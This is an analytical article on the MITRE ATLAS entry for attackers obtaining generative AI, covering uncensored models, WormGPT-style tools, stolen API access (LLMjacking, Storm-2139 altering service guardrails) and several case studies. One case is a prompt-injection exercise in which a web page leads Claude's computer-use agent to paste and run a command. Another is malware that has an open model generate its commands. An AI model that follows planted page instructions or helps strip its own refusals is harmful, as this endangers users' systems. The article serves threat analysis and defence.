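# How attackers obtain generative AI: MITRE ATLAS sub-technique AML.T0016.002

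## What the ATLAS entry says and what it covers

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the methods people use to attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it. Each technique has a number that security analysts can cite in incident reports, so that colleagues elsewhere can look up the same method. AML.T0016.002, titled "Generative AI", covers attackers who obtain a generative model and use it to produce malware, phishing messages, deepfakes or commands. The model is often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and writes text and code on request.

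AML.T0016.002 is a slightly odd fit for ATLAS. Most of the catalogue treats AI as the target, but this entry covers AI as the attacker's tool, and the victim may have no AI. Several of the entry's quirks come from this difference.

### How ATLAS is built

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and broader catalogue of attacker behaviour against computer networks. In the notes accompanying the ATLAS data, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, MITRE says the two can complement each other.

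ATLAS and ATT&CK have the same structure. A tactic is the goal an attacker pursues at one stage of an operation, and a technique is a method of reaching that goal. Some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, and MITRE links 14 of them to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart there and would make little sense outside attacks on AI. Identifiers follow the same hierarchy, so in AML.T0016.002, T0016 is the technique and 002 is the sub-technique. Sub-technique numbers start from 000.

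ATLAS links its techniques to case studies and mitigations. A case study records one incident or research exercise, which MITRE divides into steps and tags with technique numbers. A mitigation is a defensive measure, such as limiting how many requests a user may send to an AI service. MITRE notes that this limit may not help against an attack on an offline model.

Since September 2025, the data have also included a maturity label, which grades the evidence behind a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the labels. "Feasible" means the technique worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. "Realized" means a threat actor used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

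The catalogue changes quickly. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with companies such as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. Citations to ATLAS therefore need a release number, which is 2026.07 for the July 2026 data.

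### Where the entry sits

AML.T0016.002 belongs to the tactic Resource Development, which covers attackers who create, buy or steal AI artefacts, infrastructure, accounts or capabilities for later use. Within that tactic, it is a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities (AML.T0016), which covers finding and acquiring existing software. A separate technique, Develop Capabilities (AML.T0017), covers attackers who build their own.

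Obtain Capabilities has two older sub-techniques. Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000) covers published code for attacking models, such as the research libraries CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Software Tools (AML.T0016.001) covers ordinary programs, with or without AI, that an attacker uses maliciously.

MITRE has not revised the description of the parent technique, *Obtain Capabilities*, to include generative AI. The description mentions only adversarial attack code and software tools, and then continues with "In both instances". It ends by saying that an attacker may customise the capability to target a particular AI-enabled system, which does not describe someone who wants an LLM to write phishing emails very well. A reader who started with this description would have no reason to think that a chatbot counted as a capability.

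### The definition, part by part

MITRE begins the entry by describing attackers who "search for and obtain generative AI models or tools" to help with various steps of an operation. MITRE names LLMs only as an example, so the entry also covers voice-cloning programs and image generators.

The entry then lists five uses. The first is malware, but in the data file a leftover template command containing the word "undefined" appears where the technique's name and link should be. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, has a copy of the entry, titled *Generative AI*, with the words "generating malware" in that place, so the meaning is clear. The fault still matters to anyone working from the data file, because malware is the only one of the five uses without a technique number to follow.

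Three of those four are simple enough:

- Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) concerns synthetic images, audio or video that pass for a real person or event. The dupe can be a machine: MITRE notes elsewhere in ATLAS that a deepfake may get an attacker past AI-based biometric authentication.
- Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) concerns instructions for a computer to carry out.
- Phishing (AML.T0052) concerns messages that trick people into giving up passwords, money or access.

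Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) exploits a common setup in which an organisation connects an LLM to a store of its own documents. When an employee asks a question, the software fetches passages that look relevant and the model answers from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker can slip a document into the store, with false payment details for a supplier, for example, and word it so that a likely question will bring it up. The employee then trusts the attacker's claims as much as any other answer from the company's assistant. MITRE adds that an LLM can help to write such a document. This is the only one of the five uses that requires the victim to have an AI system, and MITRE rates it "Demonstrated", a grade below the entry itself.

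According to MITRE, an attacker can download an open-weight model (MITRE writes "open source") and run it locally with a program such as Ollama or vLLM, host it on cloud infrastructure, or use a service provider such as Hugging Face.

Most commercial models refuse some requests, so the attacker may also need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. ATLAS lists this as a separate technique, LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). MITRE also mentions that the attacker may have to break the developer's terms of service.

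The last and longest passage covers "uncensored" models, which need no jailbreak because somebody built or altered them not to refuse. MITRE describes two ways to alter a model. One is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The other is direct manipulation of the mechanism behind refusals, for which MITRE cites research that traced refusal to a single direction inside the model. The passage also covers uncensored models made for security professionals, which an attacker can abuse, and models whose makers openly advertise them for crime. It cites WhiteRabbitNeo for the former and a news article on WormGPT for the latter.

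The entry's references include a research paper, a security company's blog post, two articles from one news site, and posts about particular models. They are better evidence that such models exist than of how any particular attacker used one. The case studies provide evidence of use.

### The labels on the record

MITRE created the record on 12 March 2025 and last modified it on 27 May 2026. The second date is weak evidence that MITRE rewrote the entry, because dozens of other techniques, including some from 2021, have the same modification date, which looks like a bulk edit.

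The entry's platform label is "Enterprise", although ATLAS also has labels for predictive, generative and agentic AI. This choice makes sense if the label describes the kind of system under attack. LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), in which the attacker writes prompts against the victim's own model, has the generative and agentic labels. Establish Accounts and Impersonation, which any intruder might use, have only "Enterprise". Because AML.T0016.002 lacks the generative AI label, anyone who filters the data by that label will miss it.

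MITRE gives the sub-technique the maturity label "Realized". Criminals do use generative models, but MITRE's definition of the label, read strictly, requires an incident against an AI-enabled system. A phishing email written by an LLM and sent to an accounts clerk would not qualify. Since MITRE has applied the label here to attacks that use AI, it is safest to read it as meaning only that real attackers do this, whatever they attack.

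### The missing link to ATT&CK

Many ATLAS records include a pointer to the matching ATT&CK entry. Obtain Capabilities points to T1588, the ATT&CK technique of the same name, and Software Tools points to T1588.002. AML.T0016.002 has no pointer, although ATT&CK has a close match in T1588.007, "Artificial Intelligence". MITRE gives no reason, but an oversight seems most likely, since the ATT&CK entry is a year and a day older. Software that uses these pointers to translate ATLAS tags into ATT&CK will get no match for the sub-technique and at best will fall back on the parent technique.

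The two definitions overlap but are not interchangeable. MITRE based its original ATT&CK description on delegated work, in which an attacker with a public LLM is "essentially outsourcing or automating certain tasks to the tool". The later version 1.1, copied in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also covers generated text, images, audio and video for fraud and impersonation.

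| | ATLAS AML.T0016.002 | ATT&CK T1588.007 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Generative AI | Artificial Intelligence |
| Created | 12 March 2025 | 11 March 2024 |
| Platform | Enterprise | PRE (before the intrusion) |
| Uses in the definition | Malware, deepfakes, malicious commands, retrieval content crafting, phishing | Reconnaissance, scripts and payloads, social engineering, phishing in several languages, vulnerability research, obfuscation, fraud and impersonation |
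| Sources of models | Local copies, cloud hosting, service providers | Publicly available LLMs |
| Refusals | Jailbreaks, uncensored models, models advertised for crime | No mention |

The ATLAS text is mostly about the model, particularly how attackers obtain one that won't refuse their requests, while the ATT&CK text is mostly about the tasks they use it for. The ATT&CK wording closely fits a group that uses a public chatbot to translate its lures and research a software flaw. ATLAS covers the translation under phishing, but covers the research only in a general phrase about various steps of an operation. ATLAS is the better fit for a criminal who downloads a model and removes its refusals.

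MITRE says in the ATT&CK entry that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, because the behaviour takes place outside the defender's reach.

### Obtaining a model and using one

AML.T0016.002 covers how attackers obtain a generative AI model. Other ATLAS entries cover how they use it, so MITRE's definition links to the entries on deepfakes, commands and phishing.

MITRE recently made the same distinction in ATT&CK between obtaining AI and using it. Version 19, dated 28 April 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, added techniques for using AI. One is T1682, which MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* describes as attackers asking an LLM to gather and analyse public information about a target, such as its staff, technology and business partners. Another, Generate Content, covers making text, images, audio and video. Both descriptions, as they appear in the Center for Threat-Informed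 Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, refer readers to "Artificial Intelligence" for how attackers obtain access. Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026, adding what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

The line between obtaining AI and using it is still not clear-cut. MITRE excludes malicious code from Generate Content and refers the reader to Develop Capabilities and "Artificial Intelligence". As a result, asking a chatbot for a phishing email counts as use, but asking the same chatbot for a malicious script can be classified under the entry for obtaining the chatbot.

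The attacker's purpose settles most borderline cases in ATLAS. An attacker might download an open-weight model to study it, because the victim's product runs on something similar and weaknesses found in the copy may carry over. MITRE files that under Models (AML.T0002.001), a sub-technique of Acquire Public AI Artifacts. Downloading the same model to have it write malware falls under AML.T0016.002. An attacker who plants hidden instructions for a company's own chatbot has not obtained a model in this sense, because the chatbot is the target. The entry also does not cover malware that uses a public AI assistant's web page only to relay messages from its operator, which has had a separate ATLAS technique (AML.T0114) since June 2026.

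A fraudulent phone call shows how the pieces join up. Suppose an attacker wants an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice.

1. The attacker gets a voice-cloning program. This is AML.T0016.002, and it is complete before the program has produced a sound.
2. The attacker feeds the program a recording of the finance director, taken from an earnings call or a podcast, and gets back a cloned voice. This is Generate Deepfakes, AML.T0088. A few seconds of public audio can be enough, according to MITRE's *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing*.
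3. The attacker rings the clerk in the director's voice, or leaves a voicemail, perhaps with an email to back up the story. This is Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, AML.T0052.001.

MITRE's entry for AML.T0052.001 describes attackers who first obtain generative AI and then generate deepfakes to prepare for a phishing campaign.

The clerk encounters only the call. The rest happened on the attacker's machine or in an account with some provider. An investigator with a recording may be able to tell that the voice is synthetic, and so that the caller had a model, without learning which model or where it came from. When analysts include AML.T0016.002 in their account of an incident like this one, they have usually inferred it from what the model produced.

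## How attackers get access to a model

The definition of AML.T0016.002 mentions local copies, cloud hosting and service providers but does not compare them. The differences matter to defenders because the attacker's choice determines whether anyone else can see the misuse or stop it.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Cost to the attacker | Who can observe the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
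| Ordinary account | An email address, often a phone number or payment card | From nothing to tens of dollars a month, more for heavy use | The provider | The provider |
| Open-weight model | Suitable hardware and some technical skill | A computer or server rental | Nobody on a private machine; partly the host of a rented server | Nobody on a private machine; the host of a rented server |
| Uncensored model or crime tool | The same as above for a download; a seller for a tool | Free, or tens to hundreds of euros a month | The seller, and sometimes the provider of the underlying model | The seller, that provider or the police |
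| Stolen or resold access | A stolen credential or a reseller | A reseller's fee, while the victim pays for the computing | The provider, the reseller, and the account owner if logging is on | The account owner, the provider or a court |

### An ordinary account

The simplest way to get access to a model is to sign up for a hosted one. Almost anyone can afford to, and the attacker gets a stronger model than most people could run at home.

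Every prompt and answer passes through the provider's computers, which is a drawback for the attacker. The provider can scan this traffic, connect it to other activity on the account, refuse requests and close the account. The victim of the eventual attack does not see the traffic or the provider's actions.

Many requests that are useful to attackers look harmless, though. An attacker who asks for a polite payment reminder in Dutch is making the same request as thousands of real accounts departments, and the provider never sees the bank details the attacker adds afterwards. A ban also does little to stop an attacker who can open another account in five minutes.

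### An open-weight model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The download is usually free, so the main cost is hardware. Small models run on a gaming PC, but the largest do not. In late October 2026 the French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights need about a terabyte of memory, roughly thirty times what a high-end consumer graphics card holds. Compression shrinks the model with some loss of quality, but few home computers could hold even the compressed version.

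An attacker who wants to run the best open models will usually have to rent servers from a hosting company. The company knows whose card pays the bill and can shut the server down after a complaint, but it does not normally monitor what a customer's programs do. MITRE describes attackers who try to use free or rented cloud resources anonymously and spread their work over several workspaces to avoid detection.

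When an attacker runs a model on a private machine, the model's developer receives no prompts and has no account to close. The licence may forbid criminal use, but the developer has no practical way to detect a breach. MITRE notes in its entry on consumer hardware that the owner has complete control and that the devices can be hard to trace.

### Uncensored models and tools sold for crime

An uncensored model costs no more to download than any other, and its use on a private machine is just as hard to detect. Some criminals still pay for a finished product so that they don't have to choose, install and maintain a model themselves.

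WormGPT is the best-known product of this kind. It appeared on Hack Forums in the summer of 2023 and cost €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025). It ran on GPT-J, an open model that anyone could already download for free, so customers were paying largely for convenience. The developer soon closed the service and blamed the bad publicity. According to Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT had by then created demand and a brand, and successors such as WormGPT 4 followed.

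"WormGPT" is now more a type of tool than a single product. CyberScoop describes these tools as usually cobbled together from open-source models and other software. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found two with simpler origins. Their tests traced one to Mistral's Mixtral and the other to xAI's Grok. The Mixtral version was offered on BreachForums, a criminal forum, from 26 October 2024, and the Grok version from 25 February 2025. Customers subscribed and used them through Telegram chatbots, according to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*.

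The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* quotes the researchers as saying that the Grok variant "appears to be a wrapper on top of Grok". In other words, the seller had no model, only software that passed customers' requests to xAI's model with standing instructions about how to behave. xAI could in principle find and close the account behind such a tool, which would cut off every customer at once. But Mixtral's weights are public, so a seller can run it on a private server, and Mistral can't shut it down.

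Cato's tests are good evidence that the tools produce phishing emails and data-stealing scripts, but weaker evidence that customers have used this material successfully against anyone. Hackread therefore goes a little far in concluding from Cato's findings that criminals are successfully using top-tier commercial models to write it.

Buyers also take a risk, since whoever runs the chatbot can record their requests. The police can pursue the seller or the forum, but criminals have kept reviving BreachForums despite law enforcement action. The trade extends beyond text to tools such as ProKYC, which makes deepfakes for getting past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

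### Stolen and resold access

An attacker can also run a strong commercial model on someone else's account. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, described a case in May 2024 and called it LLMjacking. The case is now ATLAS case study AML.CS0030.

The intruders broke into systems that ran a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found credentials for the owners' cloud accounts. They then checked which language models those accounts could use and whether the owners had turned on prompt logging. They set up a reverse proxy, a server that relays requests, so that customers could use the models without having the stolen credentials. MITRE records that the intruders' tools could target ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

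The cloud account's owner pays for this usage. Sysdig estimated a worst case of about $46,000 a day for one Claude 2.x model, and in a later report, more than $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. These are estimates of the largest bill a victim might face and give little indication of what the access sells for. Sysdig also found attackers using stolen credentials to switch on models that the owner had never enabled.

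People who steal access to a model may use it for purposes other than cyberattacks. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that about 95% of the prompts analysed were for role-play. The thieves' motives ranged from free personal use to selling access to people banned by a provider or to entities in sanctioned countries.

Storm-2139, case study AML.CS0057, was a more organised business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members of the group used customer credentials exposed in public sources to get into generative AI accounts, including accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do and resold the access. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) says that buyers also got detailed instructions for generating harmful material, including non-consensual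 intimate images of celebrities. MITRE divides the operation into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

Microsoft sued in December 2024, before it could name anyone. In February 2025 it identified four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, prepared for a federal court in Virginia, names the four alongside defendants not yet identified and seeks the court's help in disrupting the scheme. The developer of a downloaded model would struggle to use this remedy. Microsoft ran the service that the group was abusing, so it had records to investigate and customers to protect.

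MITRE tagged neither case with AML.T0016.002. For LLMjacking it used the sibling entry, Software Tools, to cover the proxy and the program that tested stolen keys. For Storm-2139 its tags included Valid Accounts for the credentials and Generate Deepfakes for the images. Both groups and their customers obtained generative AI, on a plain reading of the definition. MITRE doesn't explain the omission. Its analysts may have seen the AI service as the victim in both cases and had more specific tags for the theft. Anyone who looks up AML.T0016.002 to learn how attackers get their models will miss both cases.

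In March 2026, ATLAS added a sub-technique that describes the customers more closely, AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005). It covers commercial services that resell access to AI models, including some obtained through LLMjacking. MITRE warns that these services mix traffic from many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to identify.

In a case from February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used proxy services to reach Claude, which it does not offer commercially in China. According to MITRE, they sent about 16 million queries through some 24,000 accounts. That is fewer than 700 queries per account on average, so a typical account may not have stood out. The companies wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, but a criminal could also go unnoticed among so many accounts.

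### The mitigations in ATLAS

MITRE links three mitigations to AML.T0016.002. One is Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001), which dates from 2023, two years before the sub-technique. Its general text advises organisations not to publish the models and data behind their products, or close equivalents. For AML.T0016.002, MITRE adds that adversaries could "acquire and adapt" such models "as operational capabilities". It uses the same sentence for the parent technique.

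This is sensible advice for the few organisations that train capable models, but it doesn't help a bank worried about phishing, which has no such model to withhold. Even for a developer, withholding a model works only before release, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. It also does nothing about hosted services, where attackers use a model without receiving it.

The other two are Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) and Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022). Guardrails are checks placed around a model, such as filters that inspect prompts and answers. Alignment is training that leads the model itself to refuse. On a hosted service the two work together, but a downloaded model comes with its alignment and without the developer's filters. In AML.M0022, MITRE asks developers to make alignment resist removal and warns that fine-tuning can strip it out. The market in uncensored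 models suggests that this is a serious weakness.

A fourth measure, Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019), fits the sub-technique at least as well. In it, MITRE advises providers to verify users' identities and monitor their queries for misuse. MITRE links the measure to Establish Accounts and Valid Accounts, which cover how attackers open or steal accounts, but not to this sub-technique, so readers who look up how attackers obtain generative AI won't find it.

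### Bans, identity checks and restricted release

Providers can ban accounts they catch, and identity checks make it harder for banned customers to return. Both measures push some people towards other routes. For example, some buyers of stolen access are banned users. A stolen account also gets round the identity check, because its real owner has already passed it.

A provider can also keep a model from the public altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

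The general public got a comparable model two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes it as belonging to the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The delay gives software companies time to fix known flaws, but after that, preventing misuse depends on the safeguards. Anthropic seems to doubt its own safeguards, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve.

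### The argument over open weights

One argument for restricting open weights is that a release is permanent. If a hosted model turns out to be too useful to criminals, the provider can add filters, ban users or withdraw it. The developer of an open model can't do any of these things once people have copies.

Open models are also now good enough to be useful to attackers. Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI (December 2026) reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Coding scores are an imperfect guide to what a model can do for an intruder, but they are relevant because malware is code. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre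 warned in November 2026 about attackers who use cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

Opponents of restriction can point out that withholding a model has failed before. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and researchers at Brown University replicated it before OpenAI released it. MITRE includes the episode in ATLAS as case study AML.CS0007. The episode is weaker evidence now, because a small university team could not afford to train one of today's strongest models from scratch. However, distillation is a cheaper way to reproduce some of a strong model's capabilities, and Anthropic has accused companies including Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of doing it.

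Restriction would also need many developers to agree. The recent releases above came from American, French and Chinese companies, and a rule in one country would leave the others' models available to attackers everywhere. Restriction would also hurt legitimate users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, who found American companies adopting Chinese open models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk, but they want to build up American open models rather than have fewer of them.

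Restricting access to a model makes most sense when it can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can yet do, such as exploiting software flaws far more reliably. It is probably too late to keep attackers from using models for phishing, because criminals were already paying for GPT-J in 2023, and models that write much better have been free to download since.

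## The case studies linked to the entry

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 68 case studies, and in three of them MITRE tagged a step with AML.T0016.002. Two concern KYC ("know your customer") checks, in which a bank or cryptocurrency exchange verifies a person's identity before opening an account. The third concerns an AI agent that operates a computer for its user.

| | AML.CS0033 | AML.CS0034 | AML.CS0055 |
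|---|---|---|---|
| Short title | Deepfake against mobile KYC | ProKYC | AI ClickFix |
| Actor | iProov Red Team | ProKYC, a cybercriminal group | Embrace the Red |
| Target | Mobile facial authentication service | KYC verification services | Claude Computer-Use Agent |
| Date | 2024 | 9 October 2024 | 24 May 2025 |
| Type | Exercise | Incident | Exercise |
| What the attacker obtained | A face-swapping program | The ProKYC tool | Access to ChatGPT |
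| Where the tag falls | Second of ten steps | Second of nine steps | First of eight steps |

### Deepfakes against identity checks

iProov sells face verification, and its red team tested whether a deepfake could get through a mobile KYC check. These checks usually compare the applicant's face with a photo and then run a liveness test, which looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. An active liveness test asks the person to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyses the picture. According to MITRE, the team's face-swapped video could beat the face matching and both kinds of liveness test.

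The team first collected a victim's identity details and sharp photos of their face from social networks, black-market sites or both. It then obtained a desktop program that swaps faces in live video, the step MITRE tags with AML.T0016.002. It also obtained broadcasting software and an Android app that substitutes a video stream for the phone's camera. The team used these tools to produce the deepfake, register an account with a financial app in the victim's name and pass the app's identity check. For the last step, MITRE writes only that the researchers "could then have caused financial harm".

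This case study is hard to check. MITRE lists no references for it and dates it only to the year. It calls the program Faceswap but links to a site called Swapface. The case study also omits how many attempts were made and how many services were tested, which would be useful to know because iProov sells a defence against this attack.

Still, the World Economic Forum shares iProov's concern. Its *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts that within 12 to 15 months there will be more convincing face swaps and more injection attacks, in which the attacker sends the app a video in place of the camera feed, as iProov's team did.

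ProKYC is a commercial tool for much the same attack. Researchers at Cato Networks found it on sale to criminals, and MITRE based case study AML.CS0034 on their findings. In MITRE's account, the buyer collects identity details and then pays for the tool, which is the step tagged with this sub-technique. The buyer uses the tool to forge an identity document from real and false details and to make a selfie video with the same face. The buyer then registers with an exchange, plays the video in place of the camera feed and gets a verified account.

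MITRE's text for the tagged step covers the purchase, but also the forged document, the selfie video and the camera substitution, each of which has its own step later on. An analyst who used this text as a model would apply AML.T0016.002 to nearly the whole attack, although the definition covers only obtaining the tool.

### A web page that misled an agent

AI ClickFix is the only tagged case in which the attacker obtained a language model. ClickFix is an older trick in which a web page persuades a person to copy a malicious command and run it. The security-research blog Embrace the Red tried a version of it on Anthropic's Claude Computer-Use Agent, which can open pages, click buttons and type for its user.

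The tag covers only the researcher's first step, obtaining access to ChatGPT. In the next step, which MITRE tagged as Develop Capabilities (AML.T0017), the researcher used ChatGPT to generate a website, made minor changes by hand and wrote a script to run on the victim's machine. The researcher then put the site and the script online. When a user asked the agent to visit the site, the agent clicked a button that copied a command to its clipboard. It then followed the page's instructions to open a terminal, paste the command and run it. The command fetched the script, which only opened the Calculator app, though a real attacker could have run something much more harmful.

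ChatGPT probably made little difference to the attack, beyond saving the researcher some time writing the web page. The attack worked because the agent followed instructions on that page, and it should have worked just as well if the researcher had written the page by hand. MITRE records no jailbreak at the ChatGPT stage.

### How much evidence is behind "Realized"

Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has a filter for maturity, so a security team that wants to start with proven threats can select only "Realized" techniques, which include AML.T0016.002.

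Exercises like iProov's and Embrace the Red's can support the lower label, "Demonstrated", but "Realized" requires a threat actor and a real incident, so ProKYC is the only tagged case that could support it.

MITRE classifies ProKYC as an incident but introduces the steps as how a bad actor "could use" the service. The steps are written in the past tense, and in the last one the buyer causes financial harm to the victim. Yet MITRE doesn't identify a buyer, a victim, an exchange or a sum of money. The only actor it names is ProKYC, the seller, although the buyer carries out the tagged step.

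Two other catalogues cover the case. One is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. Its entry describes a demonstration video from ProKYC that shows the tool working against the exchange Bybit. MITRE cites this entry as a reference, but it isn't independent support, because its only source is Cato's own post, which the database stores as *Report 4181*. The entry's title also uses the wording "Allegedly Facilitates" for the tool's role in fraud.

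The OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024) is more definite, calling the case a realized harm. But the OECD worked from press articles that appeared two days after the date MITRE gives for the case and probably draw on the same research. At one point it describes the harm as "fraud and potential financial losses", which would be an odd description of a known theft.

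The video could be enough to justify the label. If it is genuine, a criminal group got a fake identity past an AI-enabled check at a real exchange, which meets MITRE's definition even if nobody lost money. But the video is also an advertisement by people who sell forgery tools to criminals, which makes it less reliable as evidence. Some customers probably used what they bought, but ATLAS has no documented example.

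The dates also make it unclear what MITRE based the label on. MITRE introduced maturity labels in September 2025 and added the ProKYC case study on 7 November. If the sub-technique was labeled "Realized" from the start, MITRE must have relied on other evidence, perhaps the news coverage of WormGPT it cites in the entry.

An older case study might support the label better. In AML.CS0004, attackers bought face photos on an online black market and obtained software that turns a still photo into a video, with realistic effects such as blinking. They used the video to fool a tax system's face recognition, then sent out invoices as part of a fraud.

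MITRE tagged this software as Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000), the entry for research libraries such as CleverHans. The case study is years older than AML.T0016.002, so the analysts had no better tag, and MITRE seems not to have reconsidered it since. MITRE doesn't say whether the software used a generative model, but a program that animates a photo of a face is more like iProov's face-swapper than like CleverHans.

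### Fraud against people

All three tagged cases have an AI system as the target. This fits the purpose of ATLAS, but it means the cases illustrate only a small part of the definition. Of the four uses that MITRE numbers as techniques, only Generate Deepfakes appears in the three cases, and none of them involves an uncensored model. No case study in the whole July 2026 release is about an attacker who had a language model write phishing emails, which is probably the use most people would think of first.

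A cryptocurrency fraud uncovered by the security company Rapid7 is a good example of what is missing. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes an exposed server with phone-number lists, phishing panels, voice-dialling scripts and fake wallet apps. Rapid7 also recovered prompts, command history and project files showing that the operator had used AI coding assistants to package the apps, obfuscate code and troubleshoot builds.

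This is better evidence of criminal use than ATLAS has for any of the tagged cases, because the investigators could read the operator's requests. But the fraud targeted cryptocurrency owners, and the July release has no record of it. MITRE may intend to cover such cases elsewhere, since its *Blog Posts* include one about F3, a separate fraud framework.

### LAMEHUG, a real attack without the tag

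ATLAS includes a well-documented attack in which the attacker used a language model, but MITRE gave it a different tag. Ukrainian authorities reported the malware, called LAMEHUG, in July 2025. MITRE lists the attack as case study AML.CS0044 and dates it to June 2025. MITRE names the attacker as APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state, and the target as Ukraine's security and defence sector.

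APT28 used a compromised official email account to send a message in the name of a ministry representative. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but contained the LAMEHUG malware. Malware usually has its commands written into it, so security software can look for those fixed commands. LAMEHUG instead sent plain-language prompts to Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open-weight model, through the hosting company Hugging Face. It ran the commands the model returned to collect system information and search the user's folders for files to steal. MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* explains that commands generated this way may be harder to detect because they keep changing.

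MITRE correctly tagged the requests to Qwen as Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102), but no step covers how APT28 obtained access to the model. AML.T0016.002 would fit, because its definition lists malicious commands as a use of generative AI and Hugging Face as a source. In the iProov and ProKYC cases, MITRE used one tag for obtaining the tool and another for making the deepfake. Doing the same for LAMEHUG would give that case both AML.T0016.002 and AML.T0102.

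MITRE may have left the step out because CERT-UA, the Ukrainian team that reported the attack, had examined the malware but had not seen APT28's preparations. That would also explain why the case study has no Resource Development steps at all. But APT28 could not have called Qwen through Hugging Face without access to the service, so MITRE could safely have inferred the step. In another case study, MITRE did record that a security blogger had obtained access to ChatGPT.

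### Counting cases by tag

A search of the July 2026 data for AML.T0016.002 returns three case studies, one of them an incident. LAMEHUG also fits the definition, as do LLMjacking and Storm-2139, the two cases of stolen access. Including these three would bring the total to six case studies, four of them incidents. If the photo-to-video software in the tax fraud case counts as generative AI, the totals would be seven and five.

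A broader search helps, but each option has its own gaps:

- **The parent technique.** Searching for Obtain Capabilities and all its sub-techniques finds seven case studies. These include LLMjacking and the tax fraud, but not LAMEHUG or Storm-2139. Two of the seven involve other kinds of tool, one for rewriting executable files and one for editing the facts stored in a language model.
- **The techniques for use.** Searching for Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands along with AML.T0016.002 finds five case studies, including LAMEHUG and Storm-2139. It misses LLMjacking and the tax fraud.
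- **Phishing.** This tag doesn't show whether the attacker used AI. MITRE also applies it to a case in which the attackers altered company logos by hand to get fake websites past a detector.
- **Names of AI companies.** A text search for "OpenAI" brings up SesameOp (AML.CS0042), malware that used an OpenAI service to relay commands and stolen data. The attacker didn't use the service to generate anything, so MITRE was right to leave out AML.T0016.002.

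MITRE also tags ordinary tools inconsistently. In the tax fraud case it tagged a virtual camera app as Software Tools (AML.T0016.001), but in the iProov case it gave the same kind of app only the parent tag. A careful count therefore requires reading each case study's steps, which is manageable while there are only 68.

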